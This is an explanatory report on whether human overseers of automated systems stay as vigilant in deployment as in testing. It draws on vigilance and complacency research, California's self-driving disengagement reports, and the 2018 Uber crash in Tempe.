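# Whether Human Oversight Is as Vigilant in Deployment as in Testing

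## How an overseer's attention can differ between a test and everyday use

In human oversight of automation, a machine does a task and a person, the overseer, watches it and corrects its errors. Test drivers do this in self-driving cars under development. Radiologists who read scans alongside software and programmers who review the work of AI coding agents do something similar. Developers and regulators often judge such a system by its record with an overseer in place, so the record reflects the performance of the machine and the person together. Deployment is ordinary use by the system's intended users after tests, pilots and trials have ended. Even if the machine stays the same in deployment, the overseer may be less trained, less observed or more trusting than in testing. The overseer may also be more careful, for instance when driving their own car with their children in the back.

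### Errors, misses and harms

Take a self-driving car that makes 100 hazardous errors per million miles. A hazardous error is one that would cause harm if nobody corrected it, such as a failure to brake for a cyclist. Suppose that the overseer in the test notices and corrects 99 of the 100 in time. That share, 99%, is the catch rate. The remaining 1% is the miss rate, and over a million miles of testing one harm occurs. In general:

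harm rate = error rate × miss rate

If the people overseeing the same car, with the same software, catch 95% of its errors instead of 99%, the miss rate rises from 1% to 5%, and harms rise from one to five per million miles. At a catch rate of 90%, there are ten harms per million miles. The important quantity for deployment is therefore the factor by which the miss rate changes (the miss-rate ratio), which can be large even when a very high catch rate drops by only a few percentage points.

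The number of harms in a test doesn't show how often the machine makes errors. One car could make 100 hazardous errors per million miles with an overseer who catches 99 of them, while another makes two with an overseer who catches one. Both would cause one harm per million miles. If neither overseer were watching, the first car would cause 100 harms per million miles and the second would cause two. Predicting harms in deployment from a test therefore requires knowing the error rate or the catch rate as well as the number of harms.

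This simple formula leaves out how bad each harm is and the trouble overseers cause by stepping in when nothing was wrong. Its two factors also probably aren't independent, though the formula can make them look that way. Several of the experiments below examine how the miss rate depends on how often, and how predictably, the machine fails.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean sustained attention to a task in which the events to notice are rare. Its systematic study began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips on their screens as a watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, points out that these observers had extensive training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman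 Mackworth to find out why they were missing the blips.

Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, reduced the job to a simple, dull task. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the frequency as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour, so at most one movement in a hundred was a skip. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the final loss occurred within the first 15 minutes.

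A half-hour break fully restored performance. It is less clear what else helped. In one condition, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. According to Shalev, detection then rose sharply. But *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, attributes the improvement to the interruption itself and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. In another condition, participants were told to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, but this did not help. Neither account gives much support to the idea that a stern reminder can fix poor oversight.

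Researchers have long disputed how closely the clock resembles real monitoring. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) had 48 students watch 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on a mock air traffic control display for two hours. The signal was the number 999 in an aircraft's altitude field, which stayed up for as long as a minute. Ten signals appeared in each half-hour, and the students missed one of the 1,920 they faced between them.

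Their speed held up less well. The average time to notice a signal was 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 with 8 and 7.6 with 16, and in the 16-aircraft group it increased significantly during the session. The increase came mainly from the longest delays, which suggests lapses of attention more than a general slowing. Whether such a lapse counts as a miss depends on how soon the overseer must correct the error. A seven-second delay doesn't matter to someone reviewing code, but it is far too long if a car is drifting toward a barrier.

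### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's participants, an overseer has a machine to trust, and that trust brings a separate problem called automation complacency. This means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

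Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), from the same laboratory, describe the procedure in detail for 24 adults in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the routine caught a constant number of them, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) in every block. For the others it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both groups began by catching about the same share of the routine's failures. After the fourth block, people with the alternating routine were catching more than 80% of them, while people with the constant routine stayed at a low level. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

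Several details limit what one can conclude from this. The participants were told to focus on steering and fuel, so some of their apparent complacency may have been obedience. In the 1993 experiments, people watched the gauges very well when that was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. This suggests that competing work drew attention away from the gauges, and that the size of this effect depended on how much people trusted the routine. Within the constant group, performance did not differ significantly between routines that missed two malfunctions per block and those that missed seven. The consistency of the routine therefore mattered more than its failure rate, at least for a machine that failed far more often than anything a company would sell.

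If the result carries over, overseers may be more alert when testing a prototype than when using the finished product. A prototype whose software changes every few weeks varies in reliability, which is what kept people alert, while the finished product behaves the same way from day to day.

### When errors become rare

The amount of failure does matter in related research on people who search images for a target. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. Observers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

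The standard explanation comes from signal detection theory, which splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the observer can tell a target from a non-target. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer wants before answering "yes". In the simplest version of the theory, with Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution:

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

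false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

If d′ is 3 and c is 0, the miss and false alarm rates are both about 7%. Raising c to 1 while d′ stays at 3 increases misses to 31% and reduces false alarms to 0.6%. A shift in the criterion alone, with eyesight and skill unchanged, is therefore enough to produce a jump in misses of the size that Wolfe and colleagues saw, though these numbers are an illustration and not a fit to their data. The shift can also be reasonable, since at 1% prevalence an observer who wanted only to be right as often as possible would raise c still further, to about 1.5. It becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does with weapons, tumours and cyclists.

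In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets became rare, the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations but sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller, for two reasons. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when observers learned after every image whether they had been right, and most overseers at work get no such feedback.

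Most of those experiments used prevalences of 2% to 5%, but hazardous errors in a mature system are far rarer. The limited evidence on rarer targets is discouraging. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People watching continuously also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rarer. In a video surveillance simulation described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when there were 25.

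In the harm formula, this means that making a machine more reliable reduces harm by less than it reduces errors, because the overseer misses a larger share of the errors that remain. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, observers checking 1,000 bags would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1% prevalence. If targets stand for machine errors and misses for harms, errors become 50 times rarer but harms only about 12 times rarer. In these data, the drop in errors always outweighs the loss of attention, so harm still falls. But someone who measured the 7% miss rate in a test full of staged hazards and applied it to a product that rarely fails would expect fewer than one miss where there are three.

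### The ironies of automation

Long before most of these experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the problem lies in how engineers divide the work. Writing about chemical plants and flight decks, she described designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, mostly monitoring, and takes over when something unusual happens.

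Both parts of that job are harder than they look. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep monitoring a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Given the mock radar results, "impossible" was too strong for conspicuous signals. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions one by one, because the company installed it to decide faster and on more information than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

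Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring a plant may operate it like a beginner, just when it is behaving strangely. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. This is another difference between testing and deployment, since the first people to oversee a new system usually learned the job without it. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

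### What changes at rollout

Ten conditions that bear on attention commonly change between a test and deployment. They do not all push the same way.

| Condition | Common change from test to deployment | Likely push on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks its overseers and can dismiss them; customers pick themselves | Down, unless the users are specialists |
| Training | A course gives way to a manual or a short video | Down, unless the users know the task better than the testers did |
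| Pay | A wage for watching gives way to no pay, or to pay for output | Down, most of all under pay for output |
| Shift length | Long test shifts give way to short trips, or short study sessions to full working days | Up for short trips, down for full days |
| Being watched | Cameras and supervisors disappear | Probably down |
| Expecting failure | "This is a prototype" becomes "this is a product" | Down |
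| Novelty | The first weeks give way to routine | Down over time; each new user starts afresh |
| Workload | Other tasks compete with monitoring | Down, though a little activity can relieve boredom |
| Personal stakes | The overseer's own family, patient or code is at risk | Up |
| Frequency of errors | The system improves | Down |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven, and expectation has some of the best. *The vigilance decrement* cites an analysis of 30 published studies in which participants began by overestimating how often signals would come, then reported fewer as they learned the true rate. On this view, part of the fall in attention comes from people learning how rare signals are. The effects of early experience can also last. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals detected more in later sessions, however frequent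 the signals were by then. A test driver who started on an error-prone prototype may keep good habits that a buyer of the finished car never had reason to form.

Pay and stakes help, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for some targets than for others helped people find rare ones, but prevalence had the stronger influence. Remedies in general have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including searching in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only an occasional burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. As that paper's title indicates, some people are consistently better than others at finding rare targets, so a developer who selects its test overseers well can get a catch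 rate that the public will not match.

### Being watched

Overseers in a test usually know that someone is observing them, which may make them more careful. This is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers varied the lighting and other working conditions in the 1920s and early 1930s. In the textbook account, output rose whether the lights went up or down, because the workers knew they were part of a study. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the lighting data and reported in 2011 that it did not show this pattern, though they saw weaker hints of some effect. In 2014 Jim McCambridge and colleagues reviewed 19 studies designed to detect such effects. They concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, but that little is known about when, by how much or through what mechanism. There is no standard amount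 to subtract from a test result to account for observation.

Being observed can also improve an overseer's score without improving attention. In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test on consecutive nights without sleep, and the results never got worse. Gizmodo retells the explanation, which came years later. Shackel had been pacing the room, counting the clicks, and pressing the button whenever, by that count, the pointer had gone too far. Shackel wrote that "all subjects think they are being personally evaluated" and so find some way to do well. An overseer who learns where the hazards come on a test route can likewise achieve a high catch rate without paying closer attention.

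Workers do not always put in less effort when no one is watching. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual and did more of the work themselves.

### Which way attention moves

Oversight in deployment could still be as good as in testing, or better, even though most of the arrows in the table point down. The arrows don't show the size of each effect, and one large upward effect could outweigh several small downward ones. People in a test may also care less than people doing their real job. A student who misses a 999 on a mock radar screen loses nothing, while a radiologist who misses a tumour may harm a patient and face a lawsuit. Even professional testers may not be vigilant. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the driver whose job was to watch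 the road had been looking at a phone.

High stakes in everyday use do not guarantee that overseers will be more vigilant there than in a test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, who are trained for jobs in which a miss can be fatal. Those figures come from different tasks, with targets of different difficulty, so they cannot show whether the same people would have done better or worse in a trial. Finding out would require comparing the same kind of overseer, or preferably the same individuals, on similar errors in both settings. Without that comparison, the direction and size of the change remain unknown for each system.

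## California's test drivers and the disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

One of the longest public records of people overseeing self-driving cars comes from California. From September 2014, companies testing these cars on the state's public roads had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how many miles the cars drove themselves and how often that driving ended in a disengagement. The last annual reports appeared in February 2026. Two months later, the DMV adopted new rules that dropped the requirement.

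According to *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), an analysis of the first reports, companies deliberately hired test drivers from outside software to learn how an average driver would experience the car, then gave them far more training than an average driver gets. Google told the DMV that its drivers had to prove their skills in normal conditions and against hazards such as simulated rain. Test drivers also had instructions to take control as often as they felt necessary, whether for safety, for comfort or because another road user was behaving erratically. Dixit and colleagues call the drivers "constantly alert", but nothing in the companies' reports could confirm that.

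### What companies had to report

The rule, which became section 227.50 of title 13 of the California Code of Regulations in 2018, covered disengagements started by either the system or the driver. In a system-started disengagement, the car typically detects a fault, such as a bad sensor reading or a map error, and alerts the driver to take over. In a driver-started one, the driver notices without an alert that something is wrong, or might be about to go wrong, and takes control. Only driver-started disengagements are much use for measuring vigilance, because a driver who has stopped watching the road can still respond to an alert.

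The section titled *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to describe the type of road, the conditions and the cause of each disengagement, and to state who or what had started it. They also had to report how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month.

The wording of the rule allowed companies to count disengagements differently. Companies had to report a disengagement started by the system if it followed "a failure of the autonomous technology", but the rule did not define a failure. They had to report one started by the driver if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take immediate control, but the rule did not specify who should judge that, or when. A driver who grabs the wheel because a cyclist is wobbling has a fraction of a second to decide, while the company can review the car's recordings weeks later, conclude that the car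 would have coped, and leave the takeover out. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV tried to close this gap by proposing that companies report even the takeovers that simulation showed to be unnecessary.

Reported disengagement rates differed enormously between companies. Between September 2014 and November 2015, according to Dixit and colleagues, Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz 980, or nearly one per mile. Tesla reported no disengagements and supplied no other data. For 2016, IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 2,578 disengagements at nine companies. Waymo, the new name of Google's project, had only 124 of them, although it drove 635,868 miles, over 95% of the total. Its rate was 0.2 per 1,000 miles, compared with more than 70 for the other eight companies combined.

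Waymo probably had better cars, but the companies also drove on different roads and may have counted different things. Nobody can tell from the reports alone how much each of these affected the results. In its release on the final reports (2026), the DMV said it had not designed them for comparing companies.

### A better car or a less watchful driver

Comparing one company with itself from year to year avoids some of these problems, but not the main one. The number of times a driver corrects the car depends on both how often the car errs and how often the driver notices:

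driver takeovers = error rate × catch rate + needless takeovers

Take the car that makes 100 hazardous errors per million miles, with a test driver who catches 99% of them. Suppose for now that the driver never takes over needlessly. The company reports 99 takeovers per million miles in the first year and 90 in the second. The drop could mean that the car made fewer errors or that the driver missed more of them.

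| | Errors per million miles | Catch rate | Driver takeovers | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 99% | 99 | 1 |
| Second year, better car | 91 | 99% | 90 | 0.9 |
| Second year, less watchful driver | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |

The report would show the same 9% improvement whether the car had become better or the driver less watchful. Harm would fall by about the same proportion as takeovers with the better car, but rise tenfold with the less watchful driver.

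The company could eventually tell the two apart by counting crashes, but that could take a long time. Over 50,000 miles of testing, it would expect four or five takeovers in either case, with about 0.05 harms for the better car and 0.5 for the less watchful driver. Even with the less watchful driver, it would have a 61% chance of finishing without any harms.

Needless takeovers make the disengagement count even harder to interpret. Drivers who take over whenever they feel uneasy will often do so when the car would have been fine. The count can therefore rise with a nervous new driver or fall with a relaxed one, even if the number of real errors caught stays the same. Automation complacency also lowers the count, so it can look like an improvement in the car.

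### Google's 69 takeovers

Over 424,331 miles in the first reporting period, Google reported 69 takeovers started by its drivers, counting only those required for safe operation. It then used a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the drivers had not stepped in. Such a simulation starts from the moment the driver took over, lets the software keep driving, and predicts how the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians would have moved. Google concluded that 13 of the 69 would have ended in a collision. The other 56 were still safety-critical, involving, for example, reading traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, or obeying traffic laws.

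These 13 cases are the best evidence in the reports that test drivers were catching dangerous errors. They amount to one simulated collision per 33,000 miles. But Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, noted in 4brad's *Google releases detailed intervention rates* that a few were not the system's fault.

The simulations depend on predictions about other people, and a real cyclist might have swerved or braked when the simulated one did not. They also cover only the takeovers that happened. If a driver overlooked an error and another motorist avoided the crash, there was no takeover to simulate. The 13 therefore include only errors that drivers caught, and are at best a rough minimum for how often the car would have crashed with nobody watching.

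If a driver missed an error and the car crashed, the crash should have appeared in the accident reports that companies filed separately. Dixit and colleagues list ten accidents in the period, nine of them involving Google cars, and the self-driving car was not at fault in any of them. So Google's drivers caught 13 errors serious enough to cause a crash and are not known to have missed any. That is a good record over a small number of errors. Drivers who missed one such error in five would still catch 13 in a row about 5% of the time.

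Soon afterwards, on 14 February 2016, a Google car in automated mode sideswiped another vehicle. The software had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would give way, and the test driver had not taken over.

Google's cars went from about 785 miles between system-started disengagements at the beginning of the period to about 5,300 at the end. Driver-started takeovers for safety did not decline in the same way. Templeton pointed out that 29 of the 69 came in the last five months, or 5.8 a month, compared with 4 a month before that. Whether they also became more common per mile depends on how many more miles the cars were driving each month by then.

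Simulated collisions had become rarer, at one per 74,000 miles. All this could mean that the car had improved and its drivers were at least as careful as before, but it could also reflect a move to harder roads or a change in which takeovers Google judged necessary.

### Reaction times and trust

Dixit and colleagues looked for signs of changes in drivers' trust in data covering 460,097 automated miles, which several companies logged between September 2014 and November 2015. At that time, companies also had to report how long the driver took to assume control after an alert. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave usable times, while others gave upper limits such as "less than one second". By 2024 the rule no longer required reaction times.

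Drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to react. For system failures, the mean was 0.83 seconds at Google (165 cases, standard deviation 0.53) and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz (487 cases, standard deviation 0.90). Reaction times can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean at Mercedes-Benz implies many quick responses and a few very slow ones. The slow ones matter most for safety, but the average doesn't show them. Mean times did not differ significantly between causes or types of road, but the comparisons were weak. For example, only 13 of the system failures happened on highways, compared with 639 on streets.

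The average is close to the 0.82 seconds that an earlier study found for braking in test vehicles. In that study, people took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars, enough time to travel about 12 more feet at 30 miles per hour. Dixit and colleagues therefore expected reactions to slow once people owned self-driving cars. The earlier study is a rare comparison between a test vehicle and people's own cars, but it concerns ordinary driving, in which nobody has to monitor a machine.

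Dixit and colleagues found that months with more system-started disengagements per mile also had more driver-started ones. The correlation was 0.73 for monthly figures and 0.82 for running totals. They concluded that drivers who had seen the automation fail trusted it less and took over more readily.

A simpler explanation is that a car that makes more mistakes, or drives on harder roads, will produce more of both kinds of disengagement even if trust never changes. The comparison also involved just two companies, one of which had hundreds of times as many disengagements per mile as the other. If the calculation pooled their monthly figures, as it appears to have done, the gap between the companies could have produced much of the correlation. The higher correlation for running totals adds little evidence, because each month's total includes all the earlier months, which makes the series smoother.

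Dixit and colleagues also cited Google's simulations as evidence for the role of trust, but if anything the simulations are evidence against it. Drivers who took over because the car was about to hit something were responding to an error, and didn't need to distrust the system in general.

The other correlation, between reaction times and the miles a company had driven so far, was 0.122 at Mercedes-Benz and 0.161 at Google. Both were statistically significant, and Dixit and colleagues suggested that drivers reacted more slowly as the technology improved and they grew more comfortable with it. Complacency would produce this pattern, but the effect is small. Accumulated miles explain about 1.5% of the variation in reaction times at Mercedes-Benz and 2.6% at Google. Reactions were roughly a tenth of a second slower for each standard deviation increase in miles.

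The mileage was also a total for the company rather than for each driver. A driver hired in the last month would be credited with all of Google's earlier miles, despite having had little time to become complacent. Reactions might also have slowed because later failures were less urgent, or because alerts had become rarer and took drivers by surprise. Testing the trust explanation would require following individual drivers and recording what kind of failure each one faced.

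Even a strong effect would have been little evidence about vigilance, because reaction time was measured from the alert. The 0.83 seconds excludes the time needed to notice a problem without an alert, which is the harder part of an overseer's job.

### Nine million miles, and the end of the reports

Testing grew about twentyfold over the following decade. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021) puts the mileage with a safety driver at nearly 2 million in the reports published that February. The final reports, for December 2024 to November 2025, covered more than 9 million miles, including some with nobody in the driver's seat.

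The reports did not become more useful for comparing testing with deployment as mileage grew, because they covered test drivers but not ordinary users. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits, or for systems below Level 3, which require the driver to watch the road throughout.

In April 2025 the DMV planned to expand disengagement reporting. Companies would have reported every month, in standard categories, and included any occasion when a test driver thought it appropriate to switch the automation off. This would have given companies less freedom to choose what to count, but a fall in disengagements could still have meant either that the cars were better or that the drivers were less watchful.

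That December, the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* described the industry as "collectively opposed". Companies argued that disengagements had no clear connection to safety and that they now had more direct ways to compare their cars with human drivers. The DMV agreed to drop the requirement altogether. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* gives as the main reason that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights". The DMV wanted data on actual failures, excluding the routine and precautionary takeovers that reflect a company's caution.

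The DMV was right that a raw count of takeovers is a poor measure of safety. But it described the old rule as covering "any deactivation", including precautionary ones, when the text covered only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. That description fits the DMV's 2025 proposal better. Dropping precautionary takeovers also removes one of the few visible signs of how cautious drivers are. If these takeovers became rarer while the car's performance stayed the same, that could be an early warning of complacency.

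### What California counts now

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. Instead of disengagements, companies testing with a driver must report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction in the automation, or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft before adoption, closed one of the old loopholes by requiring companies to report these failures regardless of the outcome a simulation predicted.

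The new count still depends on the test driver's attention. If the system detects its own fault and sounds an alert, almost any driver will respond, and the company will have something to report. If the system does not detect the fault, the driver has to notice it. When the driver doesn't, and nobody crashes, there is no takeover to count, so a less watchful driver can still make the car look more reliable. It would have helped if the draft's list of what to report for each failure had included who or what started the takeover.

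Companies may also disagree about what counts as a malfunction. In the February 2016 crash, the car's sensors and computers could all have been working as designed while the software misjudged what the other vehicle would do. The new definition includes "degraded" performance, which might cover such a mistake, but a company could argue that it doesn't.

Other new measures rely less on the driver to notice an error. Companies must report hard braking by the automated system on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts if the car slows by 3 metres per second or more, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. But a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian produces no braking event, and an attentive driver who brakes early may prevent one. Companies must also report crashes and the notices that police have been able to issue since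 July 2026 for traffic violations by self-driving cars. Attentive drivers prevent some of these too, so the figures still depend on both the car and its driver.

This matters because testing with a driver is the first step towards removing the driver. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The minimum for a light vehicle before driverless deployment is 100,000 miles in total, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington.

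Fifty thousand miles is too few to measure how often a test driver catches the car's errors. At the rate of Google's simulated collisions in 2014 and 2015, a car would have one or two errors over that distance that would end in a crash if the driver didn't step in. A driver who caught both could still miss a large share of such errors over more miles. Once the driver is removed, nobody in the car can catch them. Besides meeting the mileage requirement, companies must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can bring in outside experts to assess it.

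The new rules extend reporting to some ordinary users. In a Level 3 car, the automation does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* calls this person a "fallback-ready user", someone "receptive to a request to intervene" and to evident system failures. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), manufacturers of deployed Level 3 cars must report the miles driven and any takeovers they learn of that follow a system failure. The first quarterly reports were due by 30 September 2026.

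California can now compare takeovers per mile by test drivers and by members of the public, using much the same definition of a failure. A lower rate among the public would still be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the car is more reliable, that users respond to fewer failures, or that the manufacturer never learned of some takeovers. Test drivers must also monitor the road, whereas Level 3 users mainly have to respond to the car's takeover requests. Owners who supervise Level 2 systems have the job closest to a test driver's, but California's reporting rules still don't cover those systems.

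## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. A camera inside the car had filmed her throughout the trip, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, could match the video to data from the car's sensors. California's disengagement reports, by contrast, record what test drivers did but not where they were looking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is one of the most detailed accounts of an overseer missing an error.

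### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at 44 miles per hour on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
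| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
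| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, and begins one second of suppressed braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg in good time but failed to predict where she was going. It estimated an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. While Herzberg walked across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane.

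By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid the pedestrian without braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of change to 5 metres per second cubed. It had also programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, as in Tempe, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

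### The last safeguard

The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, also resulted in either no collision or a much slower one.

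Uber had technical reasons for each of these decisions, but together they left Vasquez as the only safeguard against an error like this one. The pause in braking made sense only if the driver was already watching the road. In terms of the harm formula, Uber accepted a higher rate of uncorrected machine errors because it assumed the driver's miss rate was close to zero.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left. Police tests showed the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 44 miles per hour in about 2.1 seconds. So the investigators calculated that a driver had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve to stop in time.

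That deadline looks too strict. The investigators seem to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at a constant speed. The stopping distance is

v² / 2a = (64.5 ft/s)² / (2 × 29.6 ft/s²) ≈ 70 feet

which leaves 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds at 44 miles per hour, for the driver to notice Herzberg and react. The brakes would need a fraction of that time to reach full force. On the other hand, a driver who braked too late to stop might still have missed her, because a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear. That is how the Volvo avoided her in the simulations.

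The evidence on whether a driver could have seen Herzberg is weaker. A police officer driving the same car at night saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and presumably knew someone would be there. In the video from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much brighter than it looks in the video.

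Vasquez began to steer about a second after she looked up, which was not especially slow. Dixit and colleagues found a reaction time of 0.83 seconds for California test drivers responding to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that the automation was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. A disengagement report on that takeover would not have shown that she had spent much of the trip looking at something else.

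### Attention on a familiar route

Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed at least three weeks of training, which included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She had driven this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in total.

On the night of the crash, the car spent 31.5 minutes moving on public roads. Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events. The tablet had recorded no input from her around that time.

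In the three minutes or so before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Sixteen of these glances lasted less than three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. A driver who looks away for a third of the time can miss fewer than a third of the car's errors, because she will still catch many of them when her eyes return to the road. Hazardous errors are also rare, so someone could work like this for months before anything went wrong.

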